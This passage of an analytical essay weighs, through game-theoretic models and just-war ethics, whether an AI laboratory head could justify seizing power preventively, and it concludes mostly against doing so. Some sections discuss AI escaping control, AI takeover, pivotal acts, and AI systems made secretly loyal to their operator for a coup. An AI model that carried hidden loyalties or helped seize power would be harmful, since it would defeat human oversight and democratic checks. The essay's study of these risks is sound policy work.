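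Critics and defenders of the idea give opposite advice about data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend making them dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces over trying to win or slow the race. By contrast, Delaney says that people who want sabotage to remain possible might put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

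Resilience seems the better option once it is in place, because a rival gains little by attacking what it can't stop. But hardening takes years, and a government that announces such a programme tells its rivals that an attack will work now but fail later. That shift gives them a reason to attack before the work is finished.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war over AI is likely at present. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack may not eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. This last doubt corresponds to a very high value of d in the model, and at such values no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile.

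Leaders may not keep dismissing powerful AI as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This may be only a slogan, but it suggests that he considers the technology real and potentially dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think governments might take such a risk again, especially if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves in a rapid cycle.

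A war over AI might begin as a war over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over the island.

### The closing window for a laboratory leader

The commitment problem can also arise between groups that aren't states. Powell lists coups and civil wars among its results. It requires only that two groups cannot make binding promises about their future behavior, that each can use some form of power to lock in a share of what they are dividing, that using this power wastes part of what they are dividing, and that the balance of power is shifting. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races,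 one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The leaders in both races could believe they have little time left to act.

The head of a laboratory could face a rapid shift in power if her competitors catch up. In the first section's example, a bid for control was worth 68 at an 80% chance of success and 35 at a 50% chance. Suppose her chance will drop from 80% to 50% within a month, and she thinks her rival is 40% likely to take control if nobody stops him. Doing nothing is worth 60. A bid now is worth more than that and a bid next month is worth much less, so it looks to her as if she must act now or not at all.

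Waiting looks better if she will know by next month what the rival means to do. She could then leave him alone in the 60% of cases where he is harmless and act in the other 40%. On average that is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 35 = 74, which beats seizing control today even though her chance of success will have fallen so far. This assumes that the news is reliable and arrives before the rival moves. It also assumes that there is something to find out, which may not be true if her fear is preventive.

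Her board might also dismiss her. In Powell's model, a ruling faction chooses between a settlement with a foreign state and a war that would help it stay in office if won. Suppose the war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and the odds of winning are even. Whoever holds office takes 90% of the country's share and the other faction gets 10%. The ruling faction has a 30% chance of keeping office if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. With these numbers, no settlement is acceptable to both the faction and the foreign state, although a wide range of settlements would be better than war for both countries as a whole.

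A chief executive who expects to lose her post could likewise risk the company on a bid for power that its owners would never choose. But the faction in Powell's model would settle if a faction out of office received 40% instead of 10%. A leader who would keep some influence after her dismissal, perhaps a seat on a safety committee, therefore has less reason to take that risk. Money alone might not persuade someone to settle if she mainly cares about who controls the AI.

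The OpenBrain executive also fears that the state could take over her company. In Powell's model, both sides know the odds of winning, so if one side is declining, the other must be rising. Real leaders can disagree about the odds, and then both may believe that their own are getting worse. The executive may expect officials to intervene as soon as they understand what her systems can do, while the officials expect those systems to become too powerful for them to control. Each then has a motive to act early. Rivalry between states can make this worse, because a government that fears a foreign monopoly on AI has an extra reason to take charge of its own leading laboratory.

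A leader may want to act even if she could hold off her rivals indefinitely. Powell describes a separate problem, in which a state attacks because guarding against its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A laboratory head who believed she could stay ahead only by racing for the rest of her career, taking less care each year, might be more willing to consider a single decisive act.

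### How far the comparison with states holds

A company can make lasting promises that a rising state can't, because courts can hold the company to them. A laboratory that is falling behind, for example, can sell itself to the leader in exchange for shares, which carry an enforceable claim on the leader's later profits. But a rival who used AI to take over the government would control the courts as well, so contracts offer the laboratory head little protection against a seizure of power.

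Her chance of success now is also much lower than a state's. A country with a strong army may have an even chance of winning a war today. With the numbers used earlier, a preventive bid makes sense only if its chance of success now is above 12.5%, or 35% under Powell's condition, however badly things will go later. If she has only a 10% chance of taking over a country, she has no preventive reason to try, even if that chance is about to fall to zero.

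Waiting could even raise her chance of success, because better AI might make seizing control easier for everyone who has it, even as her lead over other laboratories shrinks. Her window is closing only if her own chance of success is falling, and a shrinking lead doesn't guarantee that.

A laboratory could be more dangerous than a state in one respect. Preventive attacks between states are unattractive mainly because war with a nuclear power would be ruinous, but a quiet seizure using loyal AI systems might destroy very little. If the laboratory head expected the seizure to go smoothly, a modest decline in her prospects could be enough to justify it in her eyes.

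The largest difference is in what the declining side wants. Both sides in Powell's model want as much as they can get, so losing power always leaves them worse off. The laboratory head, however, prefers shared control to her own rule. If a competitor overtakes her and goes on obeying the law, or her board replaces her with someone equally careful, she has lost her chance to seize control, but shared control is intact. To justify acting before that chance passes as self-defence, she has to show that whoever gains power from her would use it to end shared control. If she feels the urgency as soon as she hears that the board is meeting, before she has asked who would succeed her, she is probably afraid of losing her job.

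## The claim that safer hands must take control first

Suppose the laboratory head has good evidence that whoever overtakes her would end shared control. She may then reason that if somebody is going to take over, it should be the person who would do the least harm. Her rival might be more reckless, making his AI more likely to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Or he might be more tyrannical, and people would suffer more under his rule than under hers. If she is sure of either, she may come to believe that she has a duty to take control first, and that holding back would only spare her from doing wrong herself while leaving everyone else worse off.

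This reasoning doesn't even require a hostile rival, since a kind but careless one could be just as dangerous.

### A race that danger does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy AGI. The value of the prize, V, changes unpredictably over time, and each player decides how large V must be before deploying. The game ends when one player deploys, which makes that player the leader and the other the follower.

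The leader pays a cost, I, to deploy. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader collects the prize. Otherwise it causes a global catastrophe that costs each player D. Tan allows the follower a share of the prize but expects it to be about zero, because he thinks the first AGI would give its owner dominance in every domain. With that share at zero, the leader's expected payoff is

L = πV − (1 − π)D − I

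and the follower's is

F = −(1 − π)D.

The follower suffers the catastrophe despite having done nothing. A player prefers leading to following when L is greater than F. The term (1 − π)D is in both payoffs, so it cancels, which leaves

V > I/π.

The size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out, so it doesn't affect when a player would rather lead than follow. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

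D does matter to whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. L is above zero only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

When the prize is between these two thresholds, a player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if the other player deploys. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

If I = 50, π = 0.9 and D = 1,000, a player deploys once the prize exceeds about 56, though deploying yields a net gain only above about 167. At a prize of 100, leading is worth 90 − 100 − 50 = −60, which is still better than the −100 from following. If D doubles, the lower threshold stays at about 56 and the upper one rises to about 278, so a more dangerous technology widens the range of prizes at which players deploy at a loss.

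Tan's stated condition for the zone to exist is wrong. With the follower's share at zero, it is D > (πV − I)/(1 − π), which is the condition for deployment to have a negative expected value at one particular prize. The zone exists whenever the lower threshold is below the upper one, which is true if D is above zero and π is below 1. With D = 300, for example, deploying for a prize of 100 has an expected value of +10, so Tan's condition fails, but there is still a zone between prizes of 56 and 89. The corrected result is broader than Tan's because any shared danger, however small, creates a zone.

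In Tan's model, a planner who cared equally about both players would count the catastrophe twice, once for each player, and would wait until the prize exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 278 in the original example. Even a player who deployed only when it expected to gain would therefore deploy earlier than is best for the two players combined.

### Whether holding back prevents anything

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. In Tan's nuclear deterrence version of the game, by contrast, a side that waits survives and gets a payoff of zero, so the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with D.

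The strike threshold from the first section can be adapted to this case. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the laboratory head waits, and let everyone get zero if nobody deploys. At a prize of 100, deploying is worth −60 to her and waiting is worth −100q, so she should deploy only if q is above 60%. If D is 10,000 instead of 1,000, deploying is worth −960 and waiting −1,000q, and the threshold rises to 96%. D cancels out of the comparison only when q is 100%, so if she has any doubt that her rival will deploy, a large enough catastrophe will deter her.

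Inside the zone, then, the two players are in a trust game like Schelling's.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also finds that shared danger can support restraint. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, but if one accelerates alone, the slower one's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

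If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline, its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the shared danger lowers its payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate alone, so mutual restraint is stable. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, so the countries will race if c is 10 but can both hold back if c is 30.

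The result differs from Tan's because two countries that both hold back in the RAND model avoid the danger altogether, whereas a player who waits in Tan's model merely lets someone else cause it. Both models give the same result when a rival is certain to accelerate. A country facing such a rival incurs c whatever it does, so c cancels just as D does, and the country should accelerate too. Mutual acceleration is therefore a second stable outcome even when the danger is great, and Abraham and colleagues think countries need ways to verify each other's restraint to avoid it.

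They also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns a return from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose the shared danger costs 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a steady pace earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, a steady pace has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when a laboratory head would be most tempted to act.

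Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a more pessimistic model of the United States and China. In it, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. But when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, he too finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

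Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model a decision made before the race begins, while his players are already racing and assume the others will accelerate. This fairly describes some moments in a race. But a rival racing to build AGI might still stop before deploying it, perhaps because his tests go badly or his government intervenes, so the laboratory head can't set q at 100% just because he is competing with her.

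### The saviour premium

So far, both players' systems have been equally safe. Tan next supposes that a player believes its own system is more likely to be safe than the rival's. With π_self for its own safety and π_rival for the rival's, the advantage of leading over following becomes

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is the saviour premium, a player's extra incentive to go first because it believes its own safety standards are better than the rival's. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8 and D = 1,000, the premium is 100. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the player would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worth nothing.

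The premium makes D matter again, but a greater catastrophe now makes the player more eager to go first, the opposite of what one might hope. Tan infers that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone) could speed up the race if each side concluded that the other was the dangerous one.

This part of the model is also less sensitive than the cancellation to uncertainty about whether the rival will deploy. Between equally safe players, the lowest q that justifies going first approaches 100% as D grows. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8, it approaches the ratio of the two risks, 0.1/0.2, or 50%. Someone who expects an immense catastrophe, and thinks herself half as likely as her rival to cause it, would go first even if she thought him only slightly more likely than not to deploy.

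Her decision then depends on how well she can compare the two systems. In the example, believing her system is five percentage points safer is enough to outweigh the downside of deploying it. If D is 10,000, half a point is enough. Nobody can measure the safety of a system that doesn't exist yet to within half a point, and a rival's system is even harder to measure because she has probably never seen the rival's tests. As the stakes rise, a smaller error in her comparison could lead her to act.

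Her rival may be making the same comparison. Each can believe that their own system is 90% likely to be safe and the other's only 80%, but they can't both be right. If both systems are actually 80% likely to be safe, each will hurry to prevent a danger that their own system poses equally. Tan thinks that real leaders reason this way and cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

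Going first can also eliminate the safety advantage meant to justify it. In Tan's model, safety depends on time spent on research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ is how fast researchers learn. A laboratory that would reach 0.9 on its own schedule falls to 0.8 if it cuts that time by 30%, and to 0.68 if it cuts the time by half. A careful laboratory may therefore have to become as careless as its rival in order to win. It should estimate π_self for the system it would deploy in a hurry, which may be much less safe than the one it would build on its own schedule.

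### Penalties for going first and prizes for coming second

Tan proposes two ways to discourage early deployment. In the first, a developer must first put a large sum in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. A deposit of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, would make the leader wait for the planner's threshold. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much, but thinks smaller deposits would still help, particularly against survivable disasters.

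The deposit might not have to be so large. In Tan's equations, the leader loses it only if a catastrophe follows, which has a 10% chance in the example. But as he describes the scheme, the leader loses it for any uncertified deployment, safe or not. A certain loss of 200 would deter the leader as much as a 10% chance of losing 2,000.

His second proposal is to give the follower a share of the prize through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute extraordinary profits from AI. If the follower gets a share S, the prize has to exceed I/((1 − 2S)π) before anyone wants to lead. In the example, a share of 40% raises this threshold to the planner's 278. At 50%, nobody wants to lead, because the leader would pay the whole cost of deployment and get only half of the prize.

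However, a winner as dominant as Tan describes could refuse to pay, which is the commitment problem again. Sharing the prize also does little to restrain a would-be saviour. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8, she would still go first even if the prize were split equally, because her premium of 100 exceeds the cost of 50 whatever happens to the prize. A deposit could stop her, but only if she still cares about losing money when she believes the world is at stake.

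Tan also expects close monitoring to help only for a while. A leader can take its time over safety if it sees that its rival is years behind, but a rival that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### From deploying first to seizing power

Tan's model is about who deploys AI first, and deploying AI doesn't necessarily take power from anyone. The laboratory head would have to add several claims to turn the saviour premium into a case for seizing control.

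A careful developer who deploys first still needs a way to stop her rival. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, but if she releases a safe system in March, he can still release a dangerous one in April. Going first prevents a disaster in April only if her AI gives her the power to block his or gives everyone else a defence against it, and if a defence is possible, she doesn't need to rule anyone.

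She also has to count the loss of shared control and the harm a failed attempt would do, both of which the model leaves out. These were the main harms in the first section's calculation, and they can easily exceed a premium of 100.

If she fears tyranny, half of the model no longer applies. A dictator benefits from his own rule, so the harm isn't shared and doesn't cancel. She could still calculate a similar premium. Suppose the harm from tyranny is 1,000, and she thinks her rival is 50% likely to become a tyrant if he takes control but puts her own chance at 10%. The premium is then 400. But the 10% is her forecast of how she will behave once nobody can stop her, and she has never been in that position. The premium also leaves out shared control. If shared control carries a 5% risk of tyranny, her own rule would double that risk.

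Finally, being good at AI safety doesn't qualify someone to govern. A laboratory could have the best safety tests in the world and a chief executive who can't tolerate being contradicted. She would need separate arguments that she is the more careful engineer and that she would be the better ruler. Even if she were right about both, it is a further question in the ethics of self-defence whether that could justify force against someone who has not yet attacked.

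### When one optimist is enough

A group of people can act too often even if all of them are unselfish and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who could each take some step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. The step happens if even one agent takes it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent.

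Suppose the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors in agents' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly taking the step. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. If ten well-meaning laboratory heads could each seize control, and doing so would be a mistake for any of them, at least one would probably do it.

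Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a position become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence and deliberate together, or defer to the group's judgment. An agent who can't communicate with the others can still reason that if they have all looked at similar evidence and declined to act, her own estimate of the action's value is probably too high. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but an agent in a group of two should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1.

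Bostrom and colleagues give an example very close to the fear of a rival's AI. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he started Britain's own project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak up, but he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

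Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. A would-be saviour believes that seizing control is good if she does it and terrible if her rival does. Learning that nine other laboratory heads have declined might not make her doubt this, because she can tell herself that they were right to decline and that she is different. The curse applies more directly to the question of whether anyone should seize control at all.

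The same problem can also affect attempts at restraint because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it arises when any one member of a group can spoil a joint effort. If ten laboratories agree to hold back and the agreement collapses when one leaves, the most suspicious laboratory decides for all ten.

### The pivotal act debate

In AI safety circles, the argument for safer hands has taken the form of a debate about a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. People usually mean one decisive act, by a careful group with the first AGI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.

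Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AGI to kill everyone by default, defends the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that the leading group can't make the world safe by deciding not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so others will catch up. He also thinks the group can't rely on a weak and harmless AI, because anything powerful enough to stop every other project is powerful enough to be dangerous. His example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He would accept an AI that doesn't share human values perfectly if it could carry out such a task without too great a risk of mass death.

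Burning the chips would in itself be sabotage, not a seizure of control, but manufacturers could make more. To keep other projects stopped, the group would have to monitor chip factories and data centres around the world and be ready to use force against any government that resisted, and by then it would be hard to distinguish from a group that had seized power.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects that merely planning such an act does harm. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that a laboratory with this plan would have to hire people willing to attack other companies' property. Its staff would find it hard to work with outsiders and would start to distrust one another as the team grew. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down. Employees who left would spread news of the plan, and other laboratories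 would then fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he adds that such a laboratory's chief executive should be nervous too, because staff who would override other people's rights for the greater good might one day override their employer's.

Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act is invalid. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that a dangerous project will probably appear if the world lets every project continue, but he doesn't think it follows that the first laboratory has to stop the others itself. Well before AGI, it could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate everyone. Critch wants humanity to be able to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI laboratories to build that ability. He would rather many states and companies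 each contribute a part, such as a network of devices that shut down computers running rogue AI.

In a comment on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky challenged the example of a network, asking who would control it, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler. His questions are a strong reply to Critch's example, but they also count against the pivotal act, because a single laboratory that enforced a ban would face the same questions and have less right to decide the answers.

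Another commenter there distinguished a policy that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. On this view, a careful laboratory that follows Critch's advice and renounces pivotal acts is unlikely to cause a disaster itself, but a careless laboratory could still destroy the world.

Much of the disagreement is about q. Yudkowsky believes that someone will build a lethal AGI within a few years of the first group unless somebody prevents it, which puts q close to 100%. His argument requires a q that high because he is also pessimistic about the careful group. Suppose the careful group's AGI has a 10% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 1% chance. When D is very large, going first is then better only if the rival is more than about 91% likely to deploy. Critch thinks regulation could lower q and a plan for a pivotal act would raise it.

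A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought the disagreement depended most on whether institutions such as the United Nations could be persuaded to act, and said that most supporters of pivotal acts had lost hope of this. If those supporters are right, Critch's preferred alternative fails, but his warning about rivals still applies. A laboratory that has given up on persuading governments still has competitors who will respond to its plans, and it can keep those plans secret only as long as nobody who knows about them leaves.

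## The case that a defensive seizure defeats itself

Even if the laboratory head could win and would rule better than her rival, seizing control might be a mistake. The assumptions that make a seizure look necessary also imply that it would be extremely dangerous. Critics of racing to superintelligence developed this objection about states, but much of it applies to her too.

### What the case for racing implies

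*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, takes two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to risk war, loss of control of the AI, and the end of American democracy.

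The risk of war comes from nuclear deterrence. America could not dominate a country that could still destroy its cities, so a decisive advantage has to include a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might risk a limited attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to race without a serious danger of war. America's rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, power supply and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, which would require a race so close that nobody could slow down for safety. Better security would make it harder for spies to steal the AI and erase America's lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

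An AI that could defeat the world's armed forces would also cause a catastrophe if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they think a decisive advantage makes it more likely. The winner's AI would have to be better than every rival AI, which suggests that its abilities had improved too fast for rivals to keep up. Researchers would then have very little time to replace control methods that had stopped working.

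Even a superintelligence under firm control could end democracy in the country that built it. If America built it, the company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over the world, which would make a coup far more likely. Preventing this would require an AI that put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. A race leaves little time to work out how to build such an AI, and encourages secrecy that would stop the public from checking whether it had been built that way.

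Katzke and Futerman concede that fear could still lead a rational state to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States is 90% confident that it can control its AI and thinks China is 20% likely to build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will accept a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% risk. But this leaves out the risk of war. If building the AI also had an independent 12% chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 21%, and holding back would be slightly safer. Holding back would also be better if extinction were more than twice as bad as the outcome of a Chinese project. They quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance that the first atomic test would end humanity.

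### How racing can create the rival it fears

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also begin by granting the racers' assumptions. They list five possible catastrophes:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- People use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country goes to war to stop another from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up to the collapse of society.
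- Humans gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control.

Getting AI to do what its developers intend would directly remove only the danger of AI takeover. If AI takeover and four other catastrophes each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would happen about 23% of the time. Removing AI takeover would reduce this only to about 19%. Several of these dangers would also remain long after the first AGI, so winning the race would not by itself make the winner safe.

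Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing tolerable. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that acts on a false belief about its opponent's ambitions can make that belief true. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, but they think no real opponent is certain to. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries. That judgement could soon be out of date, but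 the argument requires only that the opponent hasn't already made an irreversible choice.

Their final table of payoffs gives each side 5 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 3 to a side that races alone while the other gets 0. This is a trust game like Schelling's, and they warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order. They lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone. Someone who thinks it could would restore the 4, and holding back would then be better if the opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same, compared with 33% in their version. So restraint can still be the better choice even if a first mover could win, but it requires more trust.

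### From a state to a laboratory leader

Loss of control threatens the laboratory head at least as much as it threatens a state. A racing government can keep its safety staff, but she would have to hide her plans from most of the people who normally check her AI, because they would oppose her. She would also have to give the AI a large part in taking over the country. In the first section, a 5% chance that the AI would turn on her raised her strike threshold from 32% to about 40%. A 20% chance would raise it to about 62%.

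For a racing state, the end of democracy is a side effect it might avoid, but the laboratory head plans to bring it about. She would remove the checks on power to stop someone else from removing them. Her rule might be mild, but she would leave no court or election that could stop a successor. A deputy might overthrow her, or she might die and leave her powers to someone worse. In the earlier example, an even chance that someone as bad as her rival eventually replaces her would reduce the value of her rule from 90 to about 45. A bid with an 80% chance of success is then worth 32, while waiting is worth 40 even if her rival is 60% likely to take over.

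The danger of war applies less clearly to the head of a laboratory. Everyone already knows that a laboratory builds AI, so she could hide her intentions more easily than a government could hide a national project. But she could hide them only until she succeeded. Foreign governments would then see that a private citizen had used AI to take over a nuclear power, and would have no good reason to believe she would stop at its borders. She would have to reassure them while still trying to get the armed forces at home to obey her.

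### A bid that unites its opponents

If the head of an AI laboratory is found to be preparing to seize control, the other laboratories have a reason to cooperate against her, even though they may distrust one another as much as they distrust her. Officials who had been content to leave AI companies alone would have to intervene, and members of her own board might help them.

A commenter on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the less political support a group has, the more powerful the technology it needs to achieve its aims. The commenter also thinks that AI is safer to align and test when it is weaker and less general. The laboratory head would turn everyone against her, so she would need an AI powerful enough to overcome them all, which is the kind she has least reason to trust.

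Her preparations could also create the danger she fears. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her rival will take control. With the usual numbers, waiting is worth 70 and a bid with an 80% chance of success is worth 68, so she waits. But as a precaution, she makes her AI systems secretly loyal to her. Her rival finds out, becomes frightened and starts preparing too, which raises the chance that he will seize control to 60%. Waiting is now worth only 40, so her precaution has given her a reason to strike.

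She might reply that being prepared would deter him. A known ability to undo a seizure could do that. But secret loyalties can't deter a rival who doesn't know about them, and if he finds out, he will probably see them as a means of attack.

### One potential seizer among many

There may also be more than one rival. Suppose the 60% chance of a takeover comes from four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of seizing control. If she disables one of them, the chance that at least one of the others will seize control is still about 49%.

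To stop all four rival laboratories by seizing control, she would have to defeat them all, and probably the government too. If the five laboratories were evenly matched, her chance of winning would be at most 20%. Her bid would then be worth at most 2, and she should wait unless a rival's takeover was at least 98% likely.

She may believe that she is far ahead, and she may be right. A laboratory with a large lead could have a much better chance than one in five. But each of the five knows its own unreleased systems better than its competitors', so more than one could believe it has such a lead. If all five act on the argument for defensive seizure, at most one can succeed.

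She should also ask whether she wants others to accept her reasoning. If all five evenly matched leaders acted on it, the result would be worth at most 18 to her (a 20% chance of an outcome worth 90), even if losing were no worse than her rival's rule. If none of them did, and a 60% risk of takeover from other motives remained, it would be worth 40. She would therefore do better if nobody accepted the argument. She can't choose for the other four, and she could still reject the argument in public while following it in private. None of them would help her seize control for herself, but they could join her in a public effort to prevent all seizures.

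### Alternatives to seizing and waiting

The calculation so far compares a seizure with doing nothing. When her rival is 60% likely to take control, waiting is worth 40 and seizing 68, so she seems to have a strong case. But suppose that she can expose or block him at a cost of 5 and reduce the chance of his success to 20%. This is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 5 = 75,

which is better than either. It preserves shared control in most cases and doesn't require her to win a contest for power.

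Depending on what she knows, she could take her evidence to her board, a regulator or the police, ask a court to stop the rival, brief legislators, or publish what she has found. She could also form a coalition with other laboratories, whose staff and computing power might make a takeover harder. Forethought recommends that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most advanced AI with several groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

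These measures have an advantage when many actors might seize control. An audit that every laboratory has to pass can restrain all of them, including one that nobody suspects. It would also restrain the laboratory head, so her rivals would have less to fear from her.

The measures have to work fairly well, though not perfectly. At the same cost of 5, an alternative is better than the bid worth 68 only if it reduces the chance of a takeover to below 27%. If four rivals each have a 20% chance, halving each one's chance still leaves a total of about 34%, which isn't enough. To bring the total down to 20%, she would have to reduce each rival's chance to about 5%. That would be a large improvement, and it is uncertain whether audits or court orders could achieve it. However, the 68 assumes that she has an 80% chance of defeating four rivals, which is very generous. If her chance is 60%, a bid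 is worth 46, and halving each rival's chance is clearly better, at about 61.

### Whether a seizure could count as self-defence

The laboratory head calls her plan defensive. The law and ethics of war provide a test of that claim, because they have long covered states that want to strike first. An early legal standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. According to *Caroline affair*, an encyclopedia article, letters between the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, and the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, helped establish that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

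Neither fictional seizure from the first section comes close, because both men prepare long before they act.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer sets a less strict standard. He rejects purely preventive attacks because they kill soldiers who may never have become a danger to anyone. But he thinks a country may strike before an attack is about to begin if a rival has shown a clear intent to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and has created a situation in which anything other than fighting greatly increases the risk. Boasts and ordinary arms races don't meet this test.

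Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that if war came, it would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer considers Israel's first strike legitimate even though he thinks Egypt probably didn't intend to start the war. He says fear alone gives no right to attack, but Israel had a "just fear" because it was really in danger and Egypt meant to endanger it. By this standard, a competitor who buys more chips or stops publishing hasn't threatened anyone. A competitor who had provably built secret loyalties into military AI would come much closer to posing a sufficient threat.

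The laboratory head would still have to show that nothing milder would work. Walzer thinks a state may strike sooner than an individual in a settled society because the state has no police to call. A laboratory head can usually turn to police, courts and regulators, so she should have to wait longer than a state would before using force.

Two philosophers offer arguments that may be more favourable to a laboratory head whose last chance to act comes long before her rival's attack. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that preemptive war differs from preventive war in how certain an unjustified violation of rights is, not in how soon it will happen. Dipert doubts that traditional just war theory absolutely forbids preventive war, and holds that whether such a war is moral depends on how well justified the belief in a threat is. But both views also require good evidence,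 and the expected-value argument can favour seizing control when she thinks her rival is only 32% likely to do so, which is very far from certain.

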